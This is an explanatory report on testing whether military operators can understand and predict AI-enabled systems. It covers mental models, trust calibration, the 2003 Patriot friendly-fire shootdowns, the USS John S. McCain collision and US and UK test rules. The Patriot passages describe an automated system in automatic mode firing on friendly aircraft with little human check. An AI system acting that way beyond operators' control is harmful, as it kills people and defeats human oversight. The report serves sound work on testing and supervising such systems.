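# Testing whether operators can understand and predict AI-enabled military systems

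## What does it mean to understand and predict an AI-enabled system?

An AI-enabled military system uses an AI model for at least one function, such as a target recogniser that labels what a drone's camera picks up or a planner that chooses a supply vehicle's route. Armed forces put such systems through test and evaluation, in which they systematically collect and judge evidence on whether a system works and whether people can use it. The operator is the service member who uses or supervises the system, often called the "warfighter" in US documents. Some of the evidence concerns the machine alone, such as how often the recogniser picks the right label. Other evidence concerns whether the operator knows what the system will do, where it fails and when to step in.

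### The school-bus case

In April 2024 guidance, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) described a hypothetical accident in which a school bus is attacked. A classifier labels objects in a video feed and always returns its best guess, however weak. The operator thinks the classifier can return "I don't know", and so has reason to treat any label as confident.

This can happen without any unusual software fault. A common kind of classifier computes a score for each label on a fixed list and displays the label with the highest score. Suppose the labels are "military truck", "car" and "building", and their scores for a blurred object, which add up to one, are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The screen shows "military truck", just as it would if that label's score were 0.98. If the list has no label for buses, the classifier mislabels every bus, and nothing on the screen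 indicates that the designers made no provision for them.

"Understanding the system" can mean several things here, and any one of them can fail without the others. Accuracy is a property of the machine, the share of cases in a stated set of footage that the classifier labels correctly. A classifier that is right 97 times in 100 could produce this accident while working as its designers intended. Higher accuracy would make such accidents rarer, but it would not correct the operator's false belief.

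That belief is part of the operator's mental model, the set of beliefs about how the system works that the operator uses to infer its state and predict its behaviour. In the bus case, the mental model includes an output that the classifier cannot produce.

Boundary awareness is knowing where the system performs well, where it performs badly and where its performance is uncertain. An operator might know that the classifier always picks a label but not that its labels become unreliable at dusk. An operator who expects trouble at dusk, but wrongly believes the classifier can return "I don't know", will take a label as a sign that it is working well that evening.

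Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening now, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. It covers the world as well as the machine. An operator with a false mental model of the classifier might still have saved the bus by looking at the raw video or realizing that school had just ended. An operator who understands the classifier perfectly can also lose track of events because three other feeds need attention.

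Pentagon testers have treated these as separate for some years. *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021) lists mental model, boundary awareness, situational awareness and behavioural prediction as separate entries in a framework for testing how people work with AI. Pinelis was then head of testing at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the CDAO. Her slides don't define the entries, so they show that the testers saw different things to test, but little about how those things differ.

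Trust is a belief, whereas reliance means acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Whoever attacked the bus relied on the label. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system performs in each condition. An operator can trust a classifier about as much as its average accuracy deserves and still be quite wrong about what it does with a blurred bus.

### What a mental model has to get right

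A mental model can be useful without being correct in detail. Suppose an operator thinks that the recogniser finds trucks by looking for wheels. This is probably false as a description of a neural network, but it leads her to predict, correctly in this example, that the recogniser will miss trucks in deep snow or behind a low wall. Her colleague has a degree in machine learning and can describe the network layer by layer, but he wrongly assumes that it has an "unknown" label. Although he describes the network more accurately, he will expect the recogniser to label an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a bus, as "unknown", when it will actually give the bus one of its existing labels.

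An operator who relies on the wheel theory will predict wrongly when wheels don't match the cues the recogniser actually uses. For example, the recogniser might ignore a farm trailer with large wheels, or detect a truck under netting. Whether these errors matter depends on the mission. If trailers never appear in the area, the theory is good enough, and correcting it would take training time without improving the operator's predictions, but in an area full of farms the theory is dangerous. A mental model therefore needs to predict the system's behaviour well enough for the task, and testers can't judge whether it does until they have specified which cases the task will involve.

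Different people need different mental models of the same system. The operator needs to know what a label on the screen does and does not imply for the next few seconds. A commander deciding whether to deploy the system has more use for its error rates over a whole operation and the weather in which its performance collapses. Maintainers need to distinguish the symptoms of a dirty lens from those of a faulty software load. Testers need to be the most skeptical, because they use their mental model to guess where the system will fail and choose the next trial accordingly.

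Work on AI in general and on military readiness both treat the user as part of what must be assessed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predicting whether an AI system will give a valid result requires considering the human user and the context of use as well as the system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) includes "human readiness" in a military system's readiness: whether end users understand the system's capabilities and limitations, and whether clear doctrine exists on when it may act alone. Some systems also provide explanations, meaning information about why they produced a particular output, which may improve the user's mental model.

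### Predictable to whom?

The best-known treatment of these ideas for military AI is *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It starts from the demand that AI should do what we expect it to do (predictability) and do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). A crew may learn from long experience that its recogniser fails in fog but never find out why, so the failure is predictable without being understandable. An engineer may reconstruct afterwards exactly why a planner chose a flooded road, even though nobody had expected it to. Holland Michel also asks what level of each is appropriate in a given instance of use, which is a better question than simply whether a system is predictable.

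In *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR complained of "significant ambiguity" over what "understand" and "predict" mean. Part of the ambiguity surely arises because "predictable" can describe either a machine or a relation between a machine and a person. A system may behave with complete regularity, yet an operator with a particular level of training and experience may still be unable to foresee its behaviour. Testers can examine whether operators can foresee it with a prediction task, in which operators say what the system will do in a given case before they see what it does.

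Reliability differs from both understandability and predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and separates it from reliability, the extent to which the system avoids failure, because a failure can be predictable. For example, a recogniser that fails whenever its lens ices over is unreliable in winter, but a crew that knows about the problem can predict the failure.

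A system can follow a fixed rule and still surprise an operator who has watched it many times. For example, a route planner might keep a vehicle on the main road unless the expected delay exceeds ten minutes, in which case it takes the river track. An operator watches thirty runs with delays between two and nine minutes, and the vehicle stays on the road every time. On the thirty-first run the delay is eleven minutes, and the vehicle turns off towards the river. The system has no randomness, so the vehicle would do the same if the case were repeated. But none of the first thirty delays exceeded ten minutes, so those runs gave the operator no evidence that a longer delay would change the route.

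A patrol robot might choose its route each night by a random draw, north with probability 0.7 and south with probability 0.3, so that an enemy cannot learn its habits. Nobody can know in advance which route it will take on a given night, but over 100 nights the expected number of northern patrols is 70, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. In roughly 19 out of 20 such series, the number will fall between 61 and 79, so a commander can plan for fuel and wear. An operator who has to predict the route for a single night does best by always saying "north", which will be right 70 per cent of the time, and no training can improve on that. An operator who instead imitates the robot, saying "north" on a random 70 per cent of nights, will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

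*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses statistical terms for the two obstacles. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too few observations, as with the operator who has never seen a long delay, and more experience reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, as with the patrol route, so more experience does not reduce it.

They also compared how predictable a system feels to its users with how well the users predict it. In one experiment, 200 online crowdworkers interacted with a classifier that labels the sentiment of a text. When the researchers made the classifier more random, participants predicted it less accurately but felt no less able to predict it. Even so, participants who felt more able to predict the system did tend to predict it better. These were civilians using a text classifier with nothing at stake, and a trained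 crew might notice randomness sooner. Still, the result suggests that testers should not rely only on asking operators whether they find a system predictable.

### Why a learned model's limits are hard to know

Military users have long worked with machines that fail outside certain limits. Every such machine has an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it is meant to perform acceptably, and pilots learn the edges of theirs. One edge is the stall speed, below which the wing can no longer hold the aircraft up. It follows from a short formula:

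V = √(2nW / ρSC)

Here W is the aircraft's weight, n the load factor (how many times that weight the wing has to carry in a manoeuvre), ρ the air density, S the wing area and C the highest lift coefficient the wing can reach. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, n is 2, so the stall speed rises by a factor of √2, or 41 per cent. A pilot can work this out on the ground. The curve is smooth, so test pilots can measure a few points and fill in the rest. A crew can read the quantities off instruments or look them up. Most aircraft also shake or sound a warning before they stall.

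A learned model is hard to understand and predict because its performance depends on many interacting causes. An image recogniser may cope with snow and with low sun but fail when low sun falls on snow, and testing each condition separately would not reveal the problem. Even ten conditions with three settings each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which would take about 160 years to test at one trial a day.

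In other systems, engineers deal with such numbers by interpolating between test points, as with the stall curve, but this works only when behaviour changes smoothly. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes in a modern model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour. Good results at two neighbouring test points are therefore weaker evidence of how the system will behave between them than they would be for a wing. Pinelis said that testers can cover only a fraction of an AI system's operating space and that generalising from the results is "difficult to impossible".

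Other boundaries stay hidden even when they are sharp and stable. A boundary may depend on some property of the image, such as a texture or a ratio of tones, that the crew can't name and no cockpit instrument measures, or nobody may know that the boundary exists. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, traces this lack of knowledge to the training data. Those data would have to cover every input the system may meet, which is impossible in a varied and changing world. Developers fill the gaps with simulated or altered data, but they have to find the gaps first, which the committee thought could itself be "incredibly challenging". The model can behave unexpectedly when conditions in the field shift away from the training data or when something turns up that no one had imagined.

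UNIDIR (2021) describes autonomous systems as liable to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". That seems right about individual failures, but it is too strong if it means that nothing useful can be known beforehand. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which deals with language models in military decision-making, treats unpredictability as possibly inherent in such models but says that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Testers can estimate failure rates and find some of the conditions in which a system does badly, as with the patrol robot, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though its individual choices are not. Some conditions will remain untested, and an operator with good boundary awareness knows which ones they are, as well as where the system works and where it fails.

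Armed forces test systems in stages. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults. Operational testing has representative users carry out realistic missions with the system, to judge whether it is fit for use.

The National Academies credit these stages, together with long service use, with giving crews of pre-AI aircraft a broad knowledge of how hardware and software could fail, how to recognize a fault and how to correct it. Crews came to trust their aircraft largely because of this knowledge. The US Department of Defense (DoD) guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) brings the user in early by including calibrated trust and human-systems integration (fitting the system to the people who must use it) in developmental testing, so that designers can avoid costly rework.

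## Why is testing the machine alone not enough?

Operators decide when to use an AI-enabled system, what to tell it, whether to act on its output and when to stop it. They base these decisions on predictions of what the system will do, so a mission can fail because an operator predicted wrongly, even if every component met its specification. A test of the machine alone will miss this cause of failure.

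Suppose a recogniser identifies vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time in daylight and 70 per cent at dusk, while an analyst watching the raw video gets 90 per cent right at either time. If half the work falls at dusk, an analyst who knows about the weakness and uses the recogniser only by day gets 94 per cent right overall (0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 90). An analyst who uses it all the time gets 84 per cent, and one who wrongly believes it is weaker by day, and so uses it only at dusk, gets 80 per cent. Both would get 90 per cent without it.

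In a machine-only test, the recogniser would score 84 per cent, compared with 90 for the unaided analyst. A buyer might therefore reject a system that would help an analyst who knows when to rely on it. The score also doesn't show which improvements would help most. For an analyst who always uses the recogniser, another percentage point of daylight accuracy would improve results by half a point, whereas telling him that it is less reliable at dusk would improve them by ten.

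Operational testing partly accounts for how well crews understand the system, because their mistakes can affect the results. But a mission result combines the crew's performance with the machine's. A crew with a false belief about the system will pass if none of the missions depends on that belief. If the crew fails, testers still have to work out whether the cause was the sensor, the display or the crew's false belief.

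### Fewer chances to correct a mistake

In Hawley's experience, automation often increases the training that operators need, because they must understand a more complex system well enough to intervene in it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who began working on the US Army's Patriot air defence system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) says one of the most common myths about automation is that operators need to know less as a machine does more.

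The CDAO's guidance uses an autonomous underwater minesweeper to show how autonomy can make it more important for operators to understand a system. Someone steering a vehicle by remote control can see it drift off its search lane and bring it back, so a poor instruction does little harm. With an autonomous vehicle, the last chance to correct an instruction may come before launch. Suppose the operator sets a search speed that suits clear water, expecting the vehicle to slow down if the water turns murky. It doesn't slow down, and hours later it returns with a chart that shows every lane as searched. The operator's wrong prediction has affected the whole search, and ships may now follow the chart.

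If an operator has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a bad instruction at each of ten independent checks, the chance of missing it every time is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for a single check. The benefit of frequent checks is probably smaller than this, because someone who misunderstands the vehicle may overlook the same sign ten times. Still, each check offers some evidence against the false belief, while an operator waiting at the surface gets none. More autonomy can also reduce the risk. A vehicle that measured the water's clarity and adjusted its own speed would make the operator's mistake harmless.

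### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told units not to use that mode. The Army's attitude changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

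During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. They apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire.

Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and shot down a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died in the two shootdowns, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon.

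Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know that readying a launcher would make it fire or did not remember it under pressure. A classroom question could have shown that he did not know, but it might have taken a test under pressure to show that he was liable to forget. The standby procedure was also new, so he could have understood automatic mode and still not have worked out how it would interact with launchers returning from standby.

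Crews also believed that Patriot was more reliable than it was. According to Hawley, the Army's position before the war was that crews should trust the system without question. Training relied on rote drills and focused on certifying people for the duty rotation, and since 1991 the Army had cut both the training and the experience level of its crews. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of what was in the air had declined.

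Some incidents of the same kind had occurred in operational tests before the war, and in 1992 Hawley had written a working paper on the dangers of automated air defence, but the Army did not act on either. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

After the shootdowns, the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, similar incidents were still occurring in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for. A test that follows its script will therefore tend to overstate how well a crew understands the system.

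The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes. It named several shortfalls besides the operators' training. Mode IV, the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Weak data links could leave a battery's crew knowing little about what other radars were detecting. The displays, software and largely automatic operating procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced large numbers of friendly aircraft.

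Better-informed crews would not have fixed the identification equipment, and it is unclear from the public evidence whether they would have held their fire on the Tornado. The F-18 is the stronger case for testing understanding, because if the tactical director had correctly predicted what the order "ready" would do, he would have had a reason not to give it.

### The collision of USS John S. McCain

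The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The ship's computerised steering system had touch screens that let the crew transfer control of the rudder and propellers between stations. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering. In backup manual mode, one station could take control without the other's confirmation, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

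Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the captain often ordered backup mode because months of false alarms had made him distrust the automation. The mode gave him more direct control, but he did not realise that it also removed a safeguard. At about 5.19 that morning he saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered the helmsman to keep the steering and pass control of speed to a sailor at the next console, the lee helm.

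During the handover, someone also transferred the steering. The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no change of course and reported a loss of steering. The steering worked throughout, but the sailor beside him now controlled it without knowing. Each man's screen showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text.

The handover also unlinked the throttles for the two propellers. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a box to link them again, but investigators found the throttles were still unlinked. When the order came to slow down, he moved one throttle and only the port propeller slowed, which swung the ship faster to the left, towards the tanker.

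Officers then ordered the steering station at the stern to take over. The helm on the bridge and the stern station each had a red button that transferred control to that station. Many of the crew believed that both buttons sent control to the stern. So after a sailor at the stern pressed the button there and gained control, another sailor tried to help by pressing the one on the bridge, which took control back. The ships collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's first call.

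The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found no malfunction in the steering. According to its findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted, the crew would have regained control and probably avoided the collision if they had pressed the emergency override at the bridge console when steering seemed to fail.

The Navy had qualified sailors for these posts without making sure they could work the controls. Soule, in an online analysis of the accident, notes that the ship's qualification standard did not require anyone to demonstrate transferring helm and engine control between stations. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to do this either. The chief petty officer responsible for training had received less than an hour's instruction.

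At the time of the USS John S. McCain collision, the ship's lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* concludes that qualifying on one version of a system may not prepare a sailor to operate another safely. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019), the NTSB thought the crew's response cast doubt on how the Navy assesses and certifies crews.

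The investigators found causes beyond the crew's misunderstanding. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The findings also include acute fatigue, the decision to rearrange the controls in heavy traffic, and the crew's failure to warn nearby ships by radio.

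The NTSB also faulted the design. Task & Purpose quotes it as saying that the touch screens deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback when the throttles were mismatched. He might have felt the gap between two physical levers. A test of operators' understanding can therefore expose a bad control panel as well as bad training. If many crews give the wrong answer about the red button, the Navy should consider changing it.

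Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, describes the Patriot crews better than the captain of the *McCain*. He distrusted his system, which led him to choose a mode whose risks he did not know. General advice to be more skeptical would not have helped him understand what that mode did.

### What carries over to learned models

Neither accident involved a modern learned model. Patriot's automatic mode and the *McCain*'s transfer of control both followed rules that engineers had written. The important rules could, in principle, have fit on a card: in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires; the red button brings control to you. Instructors could have taught them, and examiners could have checked every answer against the design.

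A learned model may have no such card, so testers have to estimate many of the correct answers from trials before they can mark an operator's predictions. For the *McCain*, the NTSB recommended that sailors demonstrate that they can operate every function. That remedy transfers well to the modes and buttons around a model, but much less well to the model's outputs, because nobody can demonstrate proficiency on every possible image.

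Hawley calls the Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The same complaint is common about learned models such as image recognisers. He also thinks that specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) are good at predicting what kinds of error a crew will make with an automated system, but very weak at predicting how many or when. If this also holds for learned models, testers can choose useful scenarios in advance but shouldn't expect to calculate an accident rate from the results.

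Both accidents show that people can act on a false prediction while equipment works as designed, and that a crew can be formally qualified without anyone discovering the false belief. Both problems can occur however the software was built. But we can't infer from two accidents how often such beliefs cause harm, or how much harm a test would have prevented. The accidents are also a selected sample, since harmless misunderstandings rarely lead to a public investigation.

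Learned models are now in military use. US Central Command used the language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

### Does a reliable enough system need an informed user?

One objection to testing operators is that the money would be better spent on the machine. If the machine almost never fails, the operator has little to predict and can simply follow it. The Army held a similar view of Patriot before 2003, and relying on the machine had seemed to work in 1991.

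This is partly right. A gunner doesn't need to know how a laser rangefinder times its pulses. He does need to know that smoke or fog can spoil a reading, but he can learn that quickly. Where conditions are stable and the system can fail in only a few, obvious ways, an elaborate test of understanding would waste time. Operators can also do damage by interfering. Hawley points out that in an attack by large numbers of ballistic missiles, a crew that trusts the automation too little may be overwhelmed.

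Whether a system "almost never" makes a mistake depends on what one counts. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, and Patriot units shot down two of the aircraft, so 99.995 per cent of sorties passed without a Patriot shootdown. But Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same rate and calls it unacceptable. An operator who knew only the first figure would have badly underestimated the chance that the next engagement was a mistake.

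To bring the share of wrong engagements below 1 per cent in a similar campaign, the rate would have to fall to about one wrong shootdown per 450,000 sorties. Demonstrating this by trial would be very expensive. Testers who see no failures in n independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so they would need around 1.35 million sorties without a wrong shootdown, or 33 campaigns of that size. Simulation can supply some of these sorties, but only for the kinds of interference and confusion its designers thought to include.

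Testers probably can't show that a weapon used among many friendly aircraft is so reliable that the operator's understanding doesn't matter. Understanding won't always help either, because a crew facing a ballistic missile may have too little time to use what they know. In that case, most of the useful predictions have to be made earlier, when someone chooses the weapon's mode.

### Does removing the operator remove the problem?

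A more radical answer is to remove the person. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, argued for a qualified version of this in July 2026, saying that the AI should make a decision once it does so better than a person would. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports that Kendall would require the force to be confident that the AI really is better. Kendall also wants the remaining operators to be properly trained and tested.

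Hawley's experience partly supports the unqualified version. He thinks people are very poor at supervising automation for long periods, and that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable. The general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. If Hawley is right, more control will help only when crews have the knowledge and time to use it. Some crews may do so badly in tests that the better remedy is to divide the work differently between crew and machine.

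But few automated systems leave people with nothing to do. Hawley adds that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. In his experience, the military could claim to meet its own requirement for "positive human control" with little more than a "warm body" at the console. Removing that person might make less difference than it seems, and would at least make it clear that nobody was in a position to intervene.

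Even a system with no operator has someone who decides where and when to use it, and that person can wrongly predict how it will behave. The Army's biggest mistake with Patriot was arguably a wrong prediction of this kind, made by people who were not operating the system. Safeguard's automatic logic suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, and the Army came to rely on it in crowded airspace without giving enough thought to the difference.

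According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), removing operators or greatly reducing their role creates new challenges for testers. One is identifying whose predictions now matter. For an autonomous minesweeper, these people include the planner who chooses the search area and the commander who decides whether ships can safely follow its chart. Kendall's condition applies to them too, because they need to know in which waters the vehicle does better than a crew.

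## What do the rules require, and are the tests being done?

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing and took effect on 9 December 2024, requires testers to evaluate how well operators can predict what an AI-enabled system will do. The armed services' operational test agencies must collect the data for judging a system's effectiveness (whether a unit can do its mission with it) and its suitability (whether the unit can use and support it in the field). Both judgements must take into account evaluations of "human-machine integration", and the manual lists eight things to evaluate under that heading.

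### What testers have to measure

Testers have to evaluate the degree to which users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both inside its operating envelope and when it leaves it. Because the manual specifies a degree, testers need a graded result, such as the share of predictions that were right. Users predict before the system acts and interpret afterwards, and they may be able to do one without the other. For example, a minesweeper's crew might not predict that the vehicle will turn back early, but might infer from its early return that its battery is low.

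A single average would not satisfy this clause. Suppose an operator correctly predicts a recogniser's output in 95 per cent of cases inside the envelope and 20 per cent outside it. If testers use 90 cases from inside and ten from outside, the operator's average score is 87.5 per cent. With 50 of each, it falls to 57.5 per cent. The average depends on which cases the testers choose, and neither figure shows that the operator is usually wrong outside the envelope.

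Cases outside the envelope are also the hardest to prepare, because testers must first find out what the system does there. The manual requires them to combine live trials with simulation, partly to explore failures safely. Simulation helps with this only if the simulated system fails as the real one does, so testers also have to check how accurately the simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

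Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in a way that prevents a bad outcome. On the USS *John S. McCain*, the helmsman recognised that something was wrong, but the crew did not react correctly. If crews notice 80 per cent of faults and respond correctly to half of those, they deal with only 40 per cent of all faults. A tester who records only that figure won't know whether the crews need a better alarm or better training. Testers also need runs in which nothing goes wrong, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by switching the system off every time.

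The clause on trust is weaker. It calls for an evaluation of "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", including the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions. The Patriot crews of 2003 had too much confidence in their system. A questionnaire showing that crews feel confident could satisfy much of the clause as literally written, even if their confidence doesn't fall in conditions where the system performs badly.

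The manual also uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, whereas human factors specialists normally use it to mean the demands on a person. An assessment of workload in the manual's sense could therefore miss a crew that is too busy to watch the system, although another paragraph calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

The other items include usability, the tasks people and machine are meant to perform together, and the users' instructions. Evaluating the instructions might have exposed the gap in the *McCain*'s written procedures.

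### No pass mark

None of these clauses sets a pass mark. If a tester reported that operators predicted 55 per cent of a system's actions, that result would not count as a failure under any of them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving a numerical threshold out of the rules. The user of a supply planner can tolerate many surprises if each one wastes ten minutes, but one from an air defence battery can kill a friendly aircrew. Any single threshold would be too strict for the planner or too lax for the battery. Officials responsible for a system can also set a threshold in its own requirements. If they don't, the test result is easy to ignore, especially when the system is behind schedule and meets all its numerical requirements.

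The section on operational testing doesn't set a number of operators either. Test agencies have to define what makes a test adequate, but both of the manual's examples concern data, such as how much the test dataset differs from the training dataset. An agency could meet criteria like these with thousands of images and three operators. Even if all three reached the required standard, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that more than about 37 per cent of such operators would reach it (0.37³ is about 0.05).

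The manual requires each programme to have a test strategy that includes a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. The test strategy must also include model cards, short documents that describe a model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. A good model card could help testers decide which conditions to ask operators about, though it won't contain the right answer for every case.

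### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model, such as one that recognises vehicles, on examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes language models. The Pentagon intends to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies mature. The exclusion is slightly inconsistent, because test planners are still expected to account for "hallucinations", which the manual defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

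The manual does not yet cover the language model that US Central Command used in Operation Epic Fury, or a drone that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error. It makes sense to wait for workable procedures before writing detailed rules for such systems. Other rules on operational testing may still apply in the meantime, but without this manual's explicit instruction to evaluate how well users predict what a system will do.

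The Pentagon does not seem to have revised or withdrawn the manual in its first year and a half. It still appears, with no recorded change, in the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list whose most recent entry is from 10 July 2026. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended changes to the Pentagon's test policies. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise those policies by the end of the year.

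### Extra rules for autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

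The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Training and doctrine must help operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. Testers must check that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic environments, against an enemy who adapts. After a software change, they must test it again and look for new modes or conditions in which the weapon can operate.

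The directive requires an understandable interface and suitable training, and the manual adds a requirement that testers evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do. An interface can display everything and still leave a crew mistaken, as happened on the *McCain*. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it would not cover a system that plans routes for supply trucks.

The directive was due for an update in September 2026. A presidential memorandum in June had given the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine news site Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

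The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's AI-initiated systems are a possible future.

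If the change comes, operators will need different skills. An operator who initiates each action can decline to act when unsure what the system will do, but one who monitors a system that acts first has to notice a mistake and stop it in time. The manual's clause on recognising and reacting to unexpected behaviour would then matter more, and a test without time pressure would be less informative.

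The five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 create a broader duty to understand military AI. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how the military operates it. The manual makes the five principles part of operational testing. But "relevant personnel" can include engineers and auditors as well as operators, and "appropriate" is open to interpretation. An organisation could produce excellent documentation for its engineers while its operators still predicted the system's behaviour badly. The manual's separate clause on prediction is therefore useful even for a programme that takes the principles seriously.

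### What the guidance adds

Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what testing is required, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for software and cybersecurity. Most of the detail on operators' understanding is in guidance, which programmes do not have to follow.

The CDAO's guidance of April 2024, the source of the school-bus example, sets out 13 concepts to consider when testing how people work with AI. It advises programmes to commit, in their test strategies, to evaluating operators' mental models, but this advice is not binding. A programme could satisfy the manual by planning to measure how quickly crews finish a mission with the system, without assessing what they believe about it.

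An early commitment to testing operators' mental models helps because testers need operators who have had realistic training but have not yet seen the test cases. They also need records of what the system did in each case, and a contract may have to require the developer to supply them. A programme that starts planning only a month before its final test will probably have neither. In July 2026 the CDAO's website still linked to its framework for testing human-systems integration, so the office had not abandoned it.

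The Pentagon published two further guidebooks in 2025, both for developmental testing. One of them, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), calls it critical to test human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates that guidebook to 27 February.

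The Department of Defense (2025) published its guidebook on autonomous systems in September. The guidebook sets out Directive 3000.09 alongside the department's general test policies, so a tester of an autonomous weapon can find both in one place. This matters most for a weapon with little or no supervision after launch, because a tester who follows only the general policies might not think to include the people who plan its mission.

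### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

The UK's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 that puts into practice the ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. Under the principle of "understanding", relevant people must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers must include mechanisms that make this possible.

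The British principle fits an operator's needs better than the American "traceable" principle because it explicitly covers outputs. It also gives designers some responsibility for what users understand. But it is harder to test than the US manual's clause on prediction, because two testers are more likely to disagree about whether an operator "appropriately understands" a label than about whether she predicted it correctly.

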